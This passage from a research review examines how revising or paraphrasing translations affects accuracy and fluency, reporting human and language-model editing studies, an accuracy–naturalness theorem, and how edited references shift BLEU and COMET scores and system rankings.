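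| Procedure | Accuracy errors corrected | Errors of language and suitability corrected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | 18% | 37% | 21 minutes |
| Bilingual | 46% | 41% | 27 minutes |
| Bilingual, then monolingual | 54% | 44% | 34 minutes |
| Monolingual, then bilingual | 42% | 48% | 32 minutes |

The gap in accuracy between the monolingual and bilingual procedures is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02). Revisers' main difficulty was noticing the errors. They detected 31 percent of accuracy errors in the monolingual procedure and 59 percent in the bilingual one, even though they could open the source in both.

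Robert had expected monolingual revision to produce better French, because the reviser would not be influenced by Dutch sentence structure. The French was no better, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a small advantage. The scores also credit corrections without subtracting new errors, so they show how rarely monolingual editors restore lost meaning, but not how much meaning these editors remove.

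Robert and Van Waes (2014), in *Selecting a translation revision procedure*, compared the same four procedures. Ipsen and Dam (2016), in *Translation Revision*, report that monolingual revision gave poorer results in that study than the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. Adding a monolingual reading to a bilingual one therefore did no measurable harm when the same person did both.

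Mossop is more optimistic in a handbook that Robert quotes. He writes that people who try monolingual revision in workshops are often surprised by how many errors they find, and that revisers can learn to spot probable mistranslations and avoid adding new ones. Reading the translation first seems to be a good habit. Ipsen and Dam had nine students and recent graduates revise a Danish translation of a Spanish advertisement that contained 45 errors. Those who detected the most errors all began with the Danish, while those who looked first at the Spanish detected the fewest. But the participants chose their own procedures and could check the Spanish afterwards, unlike an editor who never receives the source.

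### Damage by revisers who had the source

Revisers can make a translation worse even when they have access to the source. Künzli (2007), in *Translation revision*, asked ten professional translators to think aloud while they revised three texts translated from French into German. An expert in legal translation judged their versions of a legal text. Mossop reports that four of the ten versions were worse than the draft. Only three revisers had more justified changes than unnecessary changes, new errors and missed corrections combined.

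Some revisers made unnecessary changes even while saying aloud that they shouldn't. One reviser, who went back over his changes and asked himself whether each was needed, took the longest and produced the second-best version. Tiredness probably played a part too, since those who revised the legal text first improved it and those who revised it last made it worse.

A more recent experiment shows how little revising a human translation may achieve. In *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality?*, Li and Daems (2025) gave 16 Chinese master's students short English translations of a news text and a literary text. Each student revised a human translation of one and a machine translation of the other. Every translation contained eight errors, weighted by severity to total 14 points. To score a revision, Li and Daems took the weight of the errors the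 student corrected, subtracted the weight of any the student introduced, and divided by 14. A perfect revision would score 1, and a revision that did as much harm as good would score 0.

| First version | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, literary text | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.57 |
| Machine, news text | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| Human, news text | 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.29 |
| Human, literary text | 0.01 | −0.14 to 0.14 |

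The students' revisions of the human literary translation brought almost no net benefit, and the worst added two points of error. The students were supposed to keep as much of the draft as possible, but they still made many changes to passages without errors. Li and Daems suggest that they put personal preference ahead of the guidelines. They also note that the machine translation of the literary text had twice as many accuracy errors as the human one, and that such errors are easier to spot.

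The students were working into their second language on texts of only four sentences, so their scores are weak evidence of how a professional native editor would perform. Professionals in an earlier study by Daems and Macken scored higher. But the tendency to rewrite acceptable sentences also appears in professional work. Li and Daems cite a study in which one person post-edited a machine translation of a literary text and another then revised it. The post-editor mostly corrected errors, while the reviser mostly made changes of preference.

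None of these researchers asked for a heavy fluency edit of a competent draft. Their revisers were supposed to correct errors and, in many cases, leave good sentences alone. An editor asked to make the text read better has a reason to change more of it, so the damage could well be greater, though these experiments didn't measure how much greater.

### A limit even for perfect translators

Making a translation more fluent can make it less accurate, even when nobody makes a mistake. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) use the example of the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", in which "Lehrerin" means a female teacher. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits the teacher's gender, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd.

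To turn this into a theorem, they define two quantities for any translator Q, human or machine:

- **Accuracy, A(Q),** measures closeness to the source, to a reference, or to both. An error function Δ scores each translation and is lowest when the meaning is the same. A(Q) is the average of Δ over all texts with the sign reversed, so higher is better.
- **Naturalness, N(Q),** measures how closely the translator's whole output resembles ordinary text in the target language. D is a distance between the two distributions of text, and it is zero only if they are identical. N(Q) is −D, so the highest possible value is zero.

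Naturalness in this sense is a property of the whole output, not of single sentences. Suppose "Lehrerin" occurs in one German sentence in ten thousand and "female teacher" in one English sentence in a million. A translator who always rendered "Lehrerin" as "female teacher" would use the phrase a hundred times too often. Each sentence would be grammatical, but a reader of the whole collection could tell that it was translated. The definition also ignores the source, so random sentences copied from English newspapers would count as perfectly natural, though they would be useless as translations.

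Flamich and colleagues then ask how accurate a translator can be while meeting a required level of naturalness, N:

A(N) = the maximum of A(Q) over all translators Q with N(Q) ≥ N

They prove that A(N) never rises as N rises, because a stricter requirement can only rule out translators, and the best of those left cannot be better than the best of the original group.

They also prove that the curve is concave if D is convex, as many standard distances are. Suppose two translators are each the most accurate at their own level of naturalness, and a coin toss decides which of them translates each text. The average accuracy of this mixture is halfway between theirs, and convexity guarantees that its naturalness is at least halfway between the two levels. The best translator at the halfway level must therefore be at least as accurate as the mixture. This means that each equal step towards perfectly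 natural text reduces accuracy at least as much as the step before. If the theorem applies to editing, the last improvements in fluency reduce accuracy at least as much as equal improvements made earlier.

The theorem alone does not establish that any accuracy must be lost, because it allows the curve to be flat. Flamich and colleagues argue separately that a completely flat curve is exceedingly unlikely. It would require a translator with the highest possible accuracy to also produce text with exactly the same distribution as ordinary writing, but what counts as natural English should not depend on the language a text came from. This argument is persuasive, but it shows only that some loss is almost certain, and the loss could be tiny. They expect it to be mild between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan and larger between distant ones such as German and Japanese.

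To estimate the curve, they had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, generate 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in the 2024 WMT test set. They measured accuracy with two automatic metrics and naturalness by how predictable the German was to a second language model. For each sentence, they picked the candidate with the best weighted sum of accuracy and naturalness, and repeated this with many different weights. The resulting curves fall and are concave, as the theorem predicts. But this procedure gives a concave curve that never rises whatever the candidates are, so the shape is a weak test of the theorem. The curves do show that the most accurate candidates were not always the most natural, since otherwise each curve would have been a single point.

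Human ratings of the systems at WMT in 2024 fit the same pattern. Among weaker systems, those with better accuracy also had better fluency. Among the strongest, better accuracy tended to go with worse fluency, most clearly from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. Unbabel's system led on the automatic metrics, and Flamich and colleagues write that its developers had clearly optimised it for one of them, COMET. Raters found it very accurate but less fluent, and judged other systems better overall. This evidence is only suggestive, because if no system in a leading group beats another on both accuracy and fluency, the more accurate systems in that group must be less fluent by definition.

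### Why averages hide the trade-off

Earlier researchers found that accuracy and fluency scores rise and fall together, which seems to conflict with the idea that greater fluency reduces accuracy. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* that both observations are correct. Simpson's paradox occurs when a relationship in a whole collection disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up. Here each group consists of different translations of one sentence.

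The first three rows below show translations and scores from their data, on a scale where 25 means raters found no errors. The other three scores are invented, for a long technical sentence that is hard to translate.

| Source sentence | Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| I issued you a refund of the book. | Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| I issued you a refund of the book. | Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
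| I issued you a refund of the book. | Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |
| Long technical sentence | Version 1 | 14.0 | 20.0 |
| Long technical sentence | Version 2 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| Long technical sentence | Version 3 | 18.0 | 17.0 |

In the first translation, "gab" ("gave") is less exact than "issued". The third uses the exact verb, but in a tense that Germans typically keep for formal writing. Within each sentence, accuracy rises as fluency falls, with a correlation of −0.85 for the refund sentence and −0.98 for the technical one. Over all six rows, however, the correlation is +0.78, mainly because the technical sentence is harder to translate and scores lower on both. Someone who looked only at the whole table would miss the tradeoff within each sentence and conclude that accurate translations are also fluent.

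Lim and colleagues tested this on 11,219 source segments, mostly single sentences, from WMT and 1,079 from a collection of translations by learners of Russian translation. Each segment had about ten translations. For most segments in both sets, human ratings of accuracy and fluency were negatively correlated across the segment's translations. When all the translations in a set were pooled, the correlation was positive (0.39) for WMT and close to zero for the learners' translations, perhaps because so many of those had full marks.

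They also offer a mathematical reason, based on Bayes' rule. For a source sentence x and a translation y:

log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

The probability of the source given the translation, p(x|y), represents accuracy, because it is low if the translation has lost information. The probability of the translation as target-language text, p(y), represents fluency. For a given source sentence, p(x) is fixed, and if a translator considers only good translations, p(y|x) is roughly the same for all of them. The sum of log p(x|y) and log p(y) is then nearly constant, so one can increase only if the other decreases.

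The trade-off in this argument comes partly from leaving out bad translations. Similarly, among students with equal totals in two exams, those who did better in one must have done worse in the other, even if the subjects are unrelated. Leaving out bad translations is reasonable for an editor who already has a good draft. But the probabilities are a poor substitute for human judgement. When Lim and colleagues estimated them with a translation model, the strength of the trade-off for each sentence had almost no correlation with its strength in human ratings.

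The human ratings come from error annotations, where a flaw that counts against accuracy normally does not also count against fluency. This could make the two look more opposed than they are. The study also compares finished translations by different people or systems, rather than the same translation before and after editing, so it shows which choices are available for a sentence but not how an editor would change a translation.

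### Why a poor draft can improve on both counts

The theorem of Flamich and colleagues concerns the best accuracy that anyone could reach at a given level of naturalness. Most drafts are well below that limit, and an editor can make them more accurate and more fluent at once. They say themselves that many individual sentences have a translation that is both perfectly accurate and fluent. The sentence about the bridge is one of them:

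*The ministry has temporarily closed the bridge to vehicles over 3.5 tonnes after inspectors found cracks in two of the supports.*

This reads about as well as the shorter version and keeps every detail. The editor did not need to drop "for the time being", and the "recently" missing from H_B would also fit easily into an English sentence. Editors lose such details when they do not know what the source contains, and they can avoid this by checking the source. The unavoidable losses are of the "Lehrerin" type, and even those can sometimes be repaired, since an English writer can call the teacher "she" in the next sentence.

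An editor can make a very bad draft more accurate even without the source. In a study by Krings that Mossop summarises, students of technical translation post-edited machine output from the early 1990s without seeing the original. Raters scored each sentence's quality from 1 to 5, paying special attention in the edited version to whether it gave the full and correct meaning. The average rose from 2.39 to 3.38, and the students corrected almost 80 percent of the errors. Many were gross mistakes that anyone could see and often repair from context.

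Most of the remaining errors would seriously mislead a reader. When the machine had mistaken one part of speech for another, the students corrected the error only about half the time. In the other cases, they guessed from context and general knowledge, and often wrote sentences that meant something very different from the source.

Editing without the source is riskier when the draft is good, because the editor has few obvious errors to correct and can still lose many details. References usually start from competent human translations, so evaluators cannot assume that an edit which improves poor machine output will also improve a professional translation.

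## Does thorough rewriting or revision always lower accuracy?

Thorough rewriting does not always make a translation less accurate. Läubli and colleagues did not report how the editor of H_B worked. Other researchers have described their editing in more detail, and their results range from a clear loss of accuracy to a clear gain.

### Paraphrasing a reference as much as possible

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, suspected that automatic metrics gave machines higher scores for translating literally, so they wanted German references that followed English sentence structure less closely. They had two ordinary references for the 1,997 English sentences in WMT's 2019 test set. One was WMT's own, and the other came from ten professional linguists barred from using machine translation. Other linguists at the same translation service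 then paraphrased both references.

In a trial on 100 sentences, a simple request for paraphrases produced only minor changes. Freitag and colleagues therefore asked the linguists to paraphrase each sentence "as much as possible" without changing its meaning, in four steps:

1. Read the sentence several times to understand it fully.
2. Note down the key concepts.
3. Write a new version without looking at the original.
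4. Compare the new version with the original and adjust any phrases that are still too similar.

They also suggested starting at a different point in the sentence, using as many synonyms as possible and changing the sentence structure.

The "original" here is the German reference. The instructions don't require the linguist to go back to the English, and in step 4 the linguist compares the texts to find phrases that are too similar, not to find missing content. A detail left out of the notes in step 2 could disappear without anyone noticing.

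One of the English headlines reads "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The word "as" could mean "while" or "because". The German reference translates it as "because", and both paraphrases keep that meaning: one says the churches' problems silence the bells, and the other says the churches are struggling "and so" the bells no longer ring. Both are fair paraphrases of the German, but a linguist who read only the German could not have known that the English was ambiguous.

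Raters then compared every version with the English source and scored its accuracy from 0 to 100, with three ratings per sentence.

| Reference | Ordinary version | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's reference | 85.3 | 81.8 |
| Additional reference | 86.7 | 80.8 |
| Better-rated of the two for each sentence | 92.8 | 89.1 |

Paraphrasing lowered the rating of WMT's reference by 3.5 points and that of the additional reference by 5.9. With so many sentences, chance is an unlikely cause. Even if sentence scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of each difference would be only about 0.8. Freitag and colleagues averaged the raw scores without adjusting for harsh or lenient raters, which could have distorted the comparison, but it would be a coincidence if this had disadvantaged both paraphrases.

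They also picked the better-rated paraphrase for each sentence. The resulting set averaged 89.1, which they noted is higher than either ordinary reference alone. But this compares the better of two versions with a single one. Picking the better-rated ordinary reference for each sentence gives 92.8, which is 3.7 points higher than the paraphrased set.

Choosing the higher-scoring paraphrase of each sentence also favours those that happened to get lenient raters. If the two paraphrases of every sentence were equally good, and each score contained a random error with a standard deviation of about 14 points, picking the higher score would raise the average by roughly eight points. That is about the whole difference between 81.3, the average of the two paraphrases, and 89.1, the average after selection. Finding out how much of the improvement is real would require new ratings of the selected sentences.

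### Do raters mark down free wording?

Freitag and colleagues suspect that the lower ratings are at least partly an artefact of the method. A rater can check a translation phrase by phrase if it keeps the English word order. If the translator has rearranged the sentence, the rater has to work out where each piece of information went, and may give a lower score when unsure.

This is plausible, but Freitag and colleagues did not test it. They measured how far words had moved from their position in the English sentence. When linguists paraphrased the references, the average distance rose from 5.17 to 6.43 for WMT's reference and from 5.27 to 6.88 for the additional reference, which also lost more accuracy. The greater loss could be because rearranged sentences are harder to rate or because heavier rewriting loses more content. Asking raters to mark specific errors would help to separate the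 two explanations, because a rater who finds a sentence hard to check but can't name anything wrong with it has no error to mark.

Raters do not always penalise rearranged sentences. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) describes a Czech project in which raters gave their highest scores for meaning to a reference whose translators had often restructured sentences to avoid traces of English. Unlike the German paraphrasers, these translators had checked their work against the source.

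### Rewriting with the source open

*Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues, 2023) describes how two translation scholars who also work as translators produced "optimal reference translations". They started with 130 English news articles and three Czech translations of each, which WMT had ordered from an agency; one of the three was post-edited machine output. The scholars had planned to choose the best solution for each passage from the three, but found the translations so poor in places that they had to contribute much more of their own.

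One scholar wrote a version, and the other compared it closely with the English and commented on individual passages. The first accepted or disputed each suggestion, mostly in writing. They did not aim for speed, and finished a passage only when both were satisfied. The result is closer to a new translation with a very thorough bilingual revision than to an edit of an existing text.

Eleven native Czech speakers evaluated the result: four professional translators, three translation students and four people with no translation training. They worked on 20 documents of eight consecutive passages, each about a sentence long. They saw the English alongside all four translations, in shuffled order, and scored each translation from 0 to 6 for spelling, terminology, grammar, meaning, style, suitability for Czech readers and overall quality. The optimal reference came first in every category, including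 meaning. Each agency translation outscored it on overall quality for only 4 to 6 percent of passages. The post-edited machine translation came second, ahead of the agency's other two versions.

Here, extensive rewriting coincided with better style and accuracy. But the competing translations were weak. The lowest-rated agency translation garbles a professor's name and title in one passage, so a careful translator could improve on it in every respect.

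One of the two scholars also co-wrote the study. The raters worked independently but reported sometimes recognising a translation by recurring features, such as foreign names left unchanged. They also differed in strictness: the professional translators gave an average score of 5.0, the students 5.3 and the untrained raters 5.8, which is close to full marks.

The scholars also wrote a freer version that was more idiomatic and closer to the style of Czech newspapers. Ratings of that version would have been a better test of whether polishing for fluency lowers accuracy. Zouhar and colleagues left it out of the evaluation because it did not cover every passage, since some allowed no suitable variation.

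### Mistakes made with the source in view

The raters had to edit any passage they scored below the maximum until they would give it full marks. They edited 62 percent of passages, and some of their edits introduced errors even though they could see the English text.

Some raters made the optimal references less accurate when they edited them. The optimal reference for the headline "Sony, Disney Back To Work On Third Spider-Man Film" says the companies are working together "again". A professional translator rated this 3 out of 6 and deleted "again", a loss much like the missing "recently" in H_B. An untrained rater replaced a correct translation of "jury service" with the Czech for "judiciary". In another passage, the English source misspelled the name Townshend. The scholars corrected it, but a rater restored the misspelling.

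Zouhar and colleagues conclude that when the optimal reference did not come first, the raters were at fault. But they agree with a few of the raters' edits, and in two passages they print, the optimal reference contains errors that they do not comment on.

The more serious error is in an article on a standoff between India and China. In the English source, the standoff happened when Chinese troops tried to lay a road, but in the optimal reference they try to build a railway ("železnici"). One of the agency translations makes the same mistake in very similar wording, so the scholars probably carried it over from that translation. The lowest-rated agency translation correctly has a road.

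In the other passage, a university official speaks of "our students and graduates". The optimal reference omits the graduates, although all three agency translations include them.

Two experts checked every passage against the source without time pressure and still missed a mistranslation and an omission. These are only two examples, and raters found the optimal reference more accurate overall than the others. But the examples show that comparison with the source reduces errors without eliminating them, and that a fluent mistake in an earlier draft can remain after careful revision.

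### When professionals correct a human translation

In ordinary professional work, a second person corrects a translation without trying to transform it. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) studied this kind of editing with 99 short English passages from news, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. Fifteen professionals edited Czech versions from 13 machine translation systems and an existing human reference, without knowing which was which, and translated some passages from scratch. Seventeen other professionals then reviewed the results, along with the unedited human reference and one unedited machine translation.

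The first editors changed the human reference much less than the machine translations. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the edited reference scored 0.90 against its original, while the edited machine translations averaged 0.75 against theirs. Editing also lengthened the reference slightly, from 21.76 to 22.10 words and punctuation marks per passage, so there is no sign of the trimming that an editor working only for fluency might do. Length is a crude check, though, because an editor can drop one detail and add words elsewhere.

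The reviewers marked the remaining errors and rated their severity from 0 to 3. The total severity per sentence averaged 0.59 for the unedited reference and 0.51 across all versions. Editing may have helped a little, but 17 reviewers shared 17 versions of the documents, so differences between reviewers could easily account for this gap. The benefit was much clearer for the machine translation that reviewers saw both with and without editing, where the average fell from 0.83 to 0.28 after editing.

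The reviewers were told to correct only true errors and leave matters of preference alone. They still changed the unedited human reference slightly more than the first editors had, with a similarity of 0.87. Either the reference contained many real errors or the instruction had little effect, as in several of the revision experiments described earlier.

*Beyond Human-Only* (2024), a larger study by Liu, Riley and colleagues, compared eleven ways of producing a translation. The team commissioned new human translations of 460 English passages into German and 1,175 Chinese sentences into English. One or two other professionals then corrected some versions, and a language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, corrected others using automatic feedback that pinpointed errors. The team treated machine translations in a similar way. The table gives the average MQM error score, so lower is better.

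| First version | Unedited | One human edit | Two human edits | Language-model edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, human | 3.79 | 3.53 | 3.70 | 2.76 |
| English–German, best machine | 3.30 | 2.98 | – | 3.36 |
| English–German, average machine | 6.45 | 3.83 | – | 4.02 |
| Chinese–English, human | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Chinese–English, best machine | 2.22 | 1.87 | – | 1.94 |
| Chinese–English, average machine | 3.98 | 2.23 | – | 2.45 |

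Every edited version of the human translations scored better than the original, though human editors achieved only small gains. In German, the language model changed 51 percent of the passages, compared with 35 percent for the first human editor, and reduced errors more. The amount of change is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit does harm.

The averages don't show that some passages got worse. With each kind of editing, some German passages went from few or no errors to a high error score, although more went the other way.

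MQM totals also combine accuracy with fluency and style, so a better total does not rule out a loss of meaning. The German human translation had 263 major errors, of which 149 concerned accuracy. The language model removed about 73 errors, and all of them could have been among the other 114. Liu and colleagues do not report which types of error remained after editing.

Human editors changed 68 percent of the passages in the best German machine translation, almost twice as many as in the human translation, even though the machine translation started with the better score. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors overlook mistakes in human translations because the phrasing looks familiar. A small number of edits therefore doesn't prove that a reference was good.

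Liu and colleagues rated WMT's original references alongside the new ones. The original German reference scored 2.80 and the new one 3.79. For Chinese to English, the original scored 5.63 and the new one 2.05. These differences between two human translations of the same texts, 0.99 and 3.58 points, are several times larger than any change in score that human editors made to the new ones. Two agencies could therefore quite possibly deliver translations as unequal as H_A and H_B without a damaging edit.

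### The source, the instruction and the draft

The German paraphrasers and the Czech scholars differed in so many ways that comparing the two projects cannot show which difference mattered most. The paraphrasers worked from the translation alone and were told to change as much as they could, while the scholars had the source, aimed for the best possible translation and took as long as they needed.

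Experiments with language models can change one condition at a time. In *Lost in Literalism* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues had expert translators examine human translations used to train translation models, many from older WMT test sets. The experts marked more than a fifth of the text as unnaturally literal in 40 percent of the English–Chinese examples and 34 percent of the German–English ones. When Li and colleagues had language models polish such translations before training, the trained models produced more natural text. These results concern naturalness, not accuracy.

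Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, measured accuracy and fluency separately. The drafts were machine translations of literary texts, not human references, and each model edited its own draft. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the translations out of 100, and the table shows how the scores changed after four rounds of editing.

| Model | Instruction | Source available | Accuracy | Fluency |
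|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Improve the translation | Yes | −0.2 | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Make the text read better, keep the meaning | No | −3.8 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Correct accuracy errors only | Yes | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | Improve the translation | Yes | −0.4 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Make the text read better, keep the meaning | No | −2.9 | +3.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | Correct accuracy errors only | Yes | +0.7 | +2.3 |

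Without the source, both models made the text more fluent but clearly less accurate, although they were instructed not to change the meaning. Most of the accuracy loss came in the first round. With the source, they improved fluency by a similar amount and lost almost no accuracy. The instructions were also worded differently when the source was provided, which may explain part of the difference. This is still the most direct evidence that editors who can't see the source lose accuracy as they improve fluency, and that most of this loss is avoidable.

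Even when models could see the source, the instruction affected accuracy. Models told to correct only accuracy errors became more accurate, while those asked more generally to improve the translation did not. Professional translators assessed the general edits of four models. For three of them, accuracy fell slightly, by 0.6 to 2.3 points, while fluency and style improved. The fourth, whose drafts were the least accurate, gained 3.0 points in accuracy. When translators compared DeepSeek-V3's drafts and edits side by side, they preferred the edit for accuracy in 37 of the 40 Spanish comparisons where they had a preference, and in 14 of 27 such comparisons in German.

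The evidence on time is less direct, because none of these researchers varied it separately. Zouhar and Bojar put the cost of an optimal reference, with the extra care it takes, at three times that of the cheapest agency translation. More rounds of editing do not guarantee a better result. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a second human edit slightly improved the Chinese–English score and slightly lowered the English–German one. The Czech scholars' time probably helped because they spent it comparing the translation with the source and arguing over particular choices.

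The effect of editing depends partly on the editor's skill relative to the quality of the draft. Tan and colleagues had a strong model edit a weak model's translations with the source available, and the overall score rose from 64.8 to 83.1 in one round. When the weak model edited the strong model's translations, the score fell from 85.7 to 75.9. A native English speaker who is an excellent editor of English may still judge meaning less well than the translator if only the translator could read the Chinese.

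## How do edited references change automatic scores?

Editing a reference can change a translation's automatic score even if the translation stays the same. If every system's score falls by a similar amount, their ranking stays the same, so the edit doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know which system is best. The edit does harm when it lowers the scores of good translations more than those of bad ones.

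### How BLEU counts shared words

BLEU, which dates from 2002, was for many years the most common metric. It measures how many of a translation's words, and of its sequences of up to four words, also occur in the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's single words that match the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference and is 1 otherwise. Evaluators usually multiply the result by 100. They also add up matches over a whole test set before applying the formula, but one sentence is enough to show how it works.

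In the 2020 experiment, H_B has "Suning executives met frequently with Apple in order to prepare enough stock", without the "recently" of the Chinese source. MT1 has "recently, Suning executives have been meeting with Apple frequently", followed by "in order to prepare an adequate supply". Leaving aside punctuation, capitals and the opening phrase about informed sources, MT1 has 16 words. Nine of them occur in H_B, as do five of its 15 two-word sequences, two of its 14 three-word sequences and one of its 13 four-word sequences:

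BLEU = (9/16 × 5/15 × 2/14 × 1/13)^(1/4) ≈ 0.213, or 21.3

The correct word "recently" earns nothing, because H_B does not contain it. It even lowers the score. If MT1 had left it out, the same nine words would have matched out of 15:

BLEU = (9/15 × 5/14 × 2/13 × 1/12)^(1/4) ≈ 0.229, or 22.9

A machine that made the same omission as H_B would therefore beat one that translated the sentence in full. Restoring the word to the reference solves the problem only if it goes in the right place:

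| Reference | MT1 | MT1 without "recently" |
|---|---|---|
| H_B | 21.3 | 22.9 |
| H_B with "recently" before "met" | 21.9 | 22.9 |
| H_B with "recently" at the start | 25.3 | 22.9 |

H_A keeps the date as "in recent times", but MT1 shares only four words and no three-word sequence with this part of H_A, so the BLEU formula gives zero. MT1 scores much higher against the reference with the omission than against the complete one. A high BLEU score therefore doesn't show that the reference is accurate.

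Trimming a reference also weakens the brevity penalty, BLEU's main safeguard against translations that leave out content. H_B has only 12 words here, so MT1 could drop four of its 16 words without incurring this penalty.

### Metrics trained on human ratings

Learned metrics do not depend on exact matches. COMET-22 converts the source, the translation and the reference into numerical representations and calculates a score from all three (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*). Its developers trained it to predict direct-assessment scores from earlier WMT evaluations. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*) built the more recent MetricX-25 on the language model Gemma 3 and trained it on direct-assessment and MQM scores from 2015 to 2023 (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation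 Evaluation Systems*). One version of MetricX-25 uses a reference and another does not.

A metric of this kind can treat MT1's "recently" and H_A's "in recent times" as near equivalents. H_B has no equivalent of "recently", so the metric can credit the word only by using the Chinese source. COMET-22 takes the source as input, but the source may not outweigh a faulty reference.

Zouhar and Bojar print several Czech translations of the Spider-Man headline with their scores, and these include a real omission of this kind. Two of the references are identical except that one lacks the word for "again". The machine translation expresses that idea by saying that Disney is returning. COMET-20, an earlier version of the metric that also uses the source, gave this translation 28 points against the complete reference and 15 against the one without "again". BLEU gave it 8 points against both. This is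 one headline and an old version of COMET, but it shows that a learned metric can give a translation a lower score because the reference leaves something out.

Good references can also produce very different scores. The machine translation of another headline, "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best", scored from 10 to 100 on BLEU and from 78 to 131 on COMET-20 against references that Zouhar and Bojar all consider good. The reference they call the best human translation gave the lowest scores. It reads roughly as "Three Scottish students now also belong to Europe's elite", which keeps the meaning but rearranges the sentence.

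### Lower scores but better rankings

Freitag and colleagues tested how the German references that linguists had paraphrased as much as possible affect system rankings. They used BLEU to score the 22 systems from WMT's 2019 English–German evaluation and compared the resulting ranking with that of WMT's human raters. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 with WMT's ordinary reference and 0.91 with the paraphrased version of it.

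Kendall's tau measures the same agreement by comparing systems in pairs. It is the number of pairs that the metric and the raters rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It rose from 0.72 to 0.79, so the metric and the raters disagreed on about 24 of the 231 pairs instead of about 32.

The improvement matters most among the best systems, where the ordinary reference did badly:

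| System | Human score | BLEU, ordinary reference | BLEU, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.347 | 43.6 | 15.1 |
| Microsoft (sd) | 0.311 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| Microsoft (dl) | 0.296 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| MSRA | 0.214 | 46.0 | 14.2 |
| UCAM | 0.213 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| NEU | 0.208 | 44.6 | 14.0 |
| MLLP | 0.189 | 42.4 | 13.3 |

Raters put Facebook's system first, but BLEU ranked it sixth of these seven with the ordinary reference. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU's ranking matches the raters' apart from two ties, though all seven scores are much lower and some differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

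A rise from 0.88 to 0.91 across 22 systems would be weak evidence by itself, but paraphrasing the 2018 test set raised BLEU's tau more, from 0.75 to 0.91. Freitag and colleagues also tried five other metrics on the 2019 systems. Agreement improved for four and stayed the same for TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference.

The paraphrase produced these gains even though raters had found it less accurate than the reference it was based on. The much more accurate reference, made by picking the better-rated ordinary translation of each sentence, gave BLEU the same Spearman correlation as the paraphrase, 0.91. A more accurate reference therefore does not always improve BLEU's correlation.

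A possible reason is that a larger share of the matches with the paraphrased reference concerns content. When Freitag and colleagues compared Facebook's translations with the ordinary reference, the most frequent four-word match, counting punctuation marks as words, was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. Such matches mainly show that the machine and the translator both followed the English sentence structure. With the paraphrase, the most frequent matches were "Wheeling, West Virginia", a phrase naming Christine Blasey Ford and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake". These remain because a linguist told to change everything possible still has to keep names and numbers.

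The benefit therefore probably came from the freer wording, not the lost accuracy. If a paraphraser dropped the earthquake's magnitude, one of the few informative matches would disappear. A fluency edit that both rewords and trims a translation may help a metric through the rewording but harm it through the trimming.

Ordinary references can also put a training technique at a disadvantage. Freitag and colleagues compared three systems, one trained only on existing translations and two that also learned from ordinary German text. Raters scored the first 84.5 for accuracy and the others 86.1 and 87.8. With the ordinary reference, BLEU ranked the first system highest, at 39.4 against 34.6 and 37.9. With the paraphrased reference, the BLEU scores were 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, which matched the raters' order.

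### Building a system with paraphrased references

Developers use BLEU scores to decide which techniques to keep, so a biased reference can affect the system itself. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) built two English–German systems from the same components. They used ordinary references to make design choices for one system and paraphrased references for the other, then tested both on a separate set of news sentences.

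| Measure | Developed with ordinary references | Developed with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ordinary references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human quality score, up to 6 | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

The second system scored 5.2 BLEU points lower on the ordinary references, a gap that would normally lead developers to reject it. But professional linguists rated it clearly higher on 1,000 sentences.

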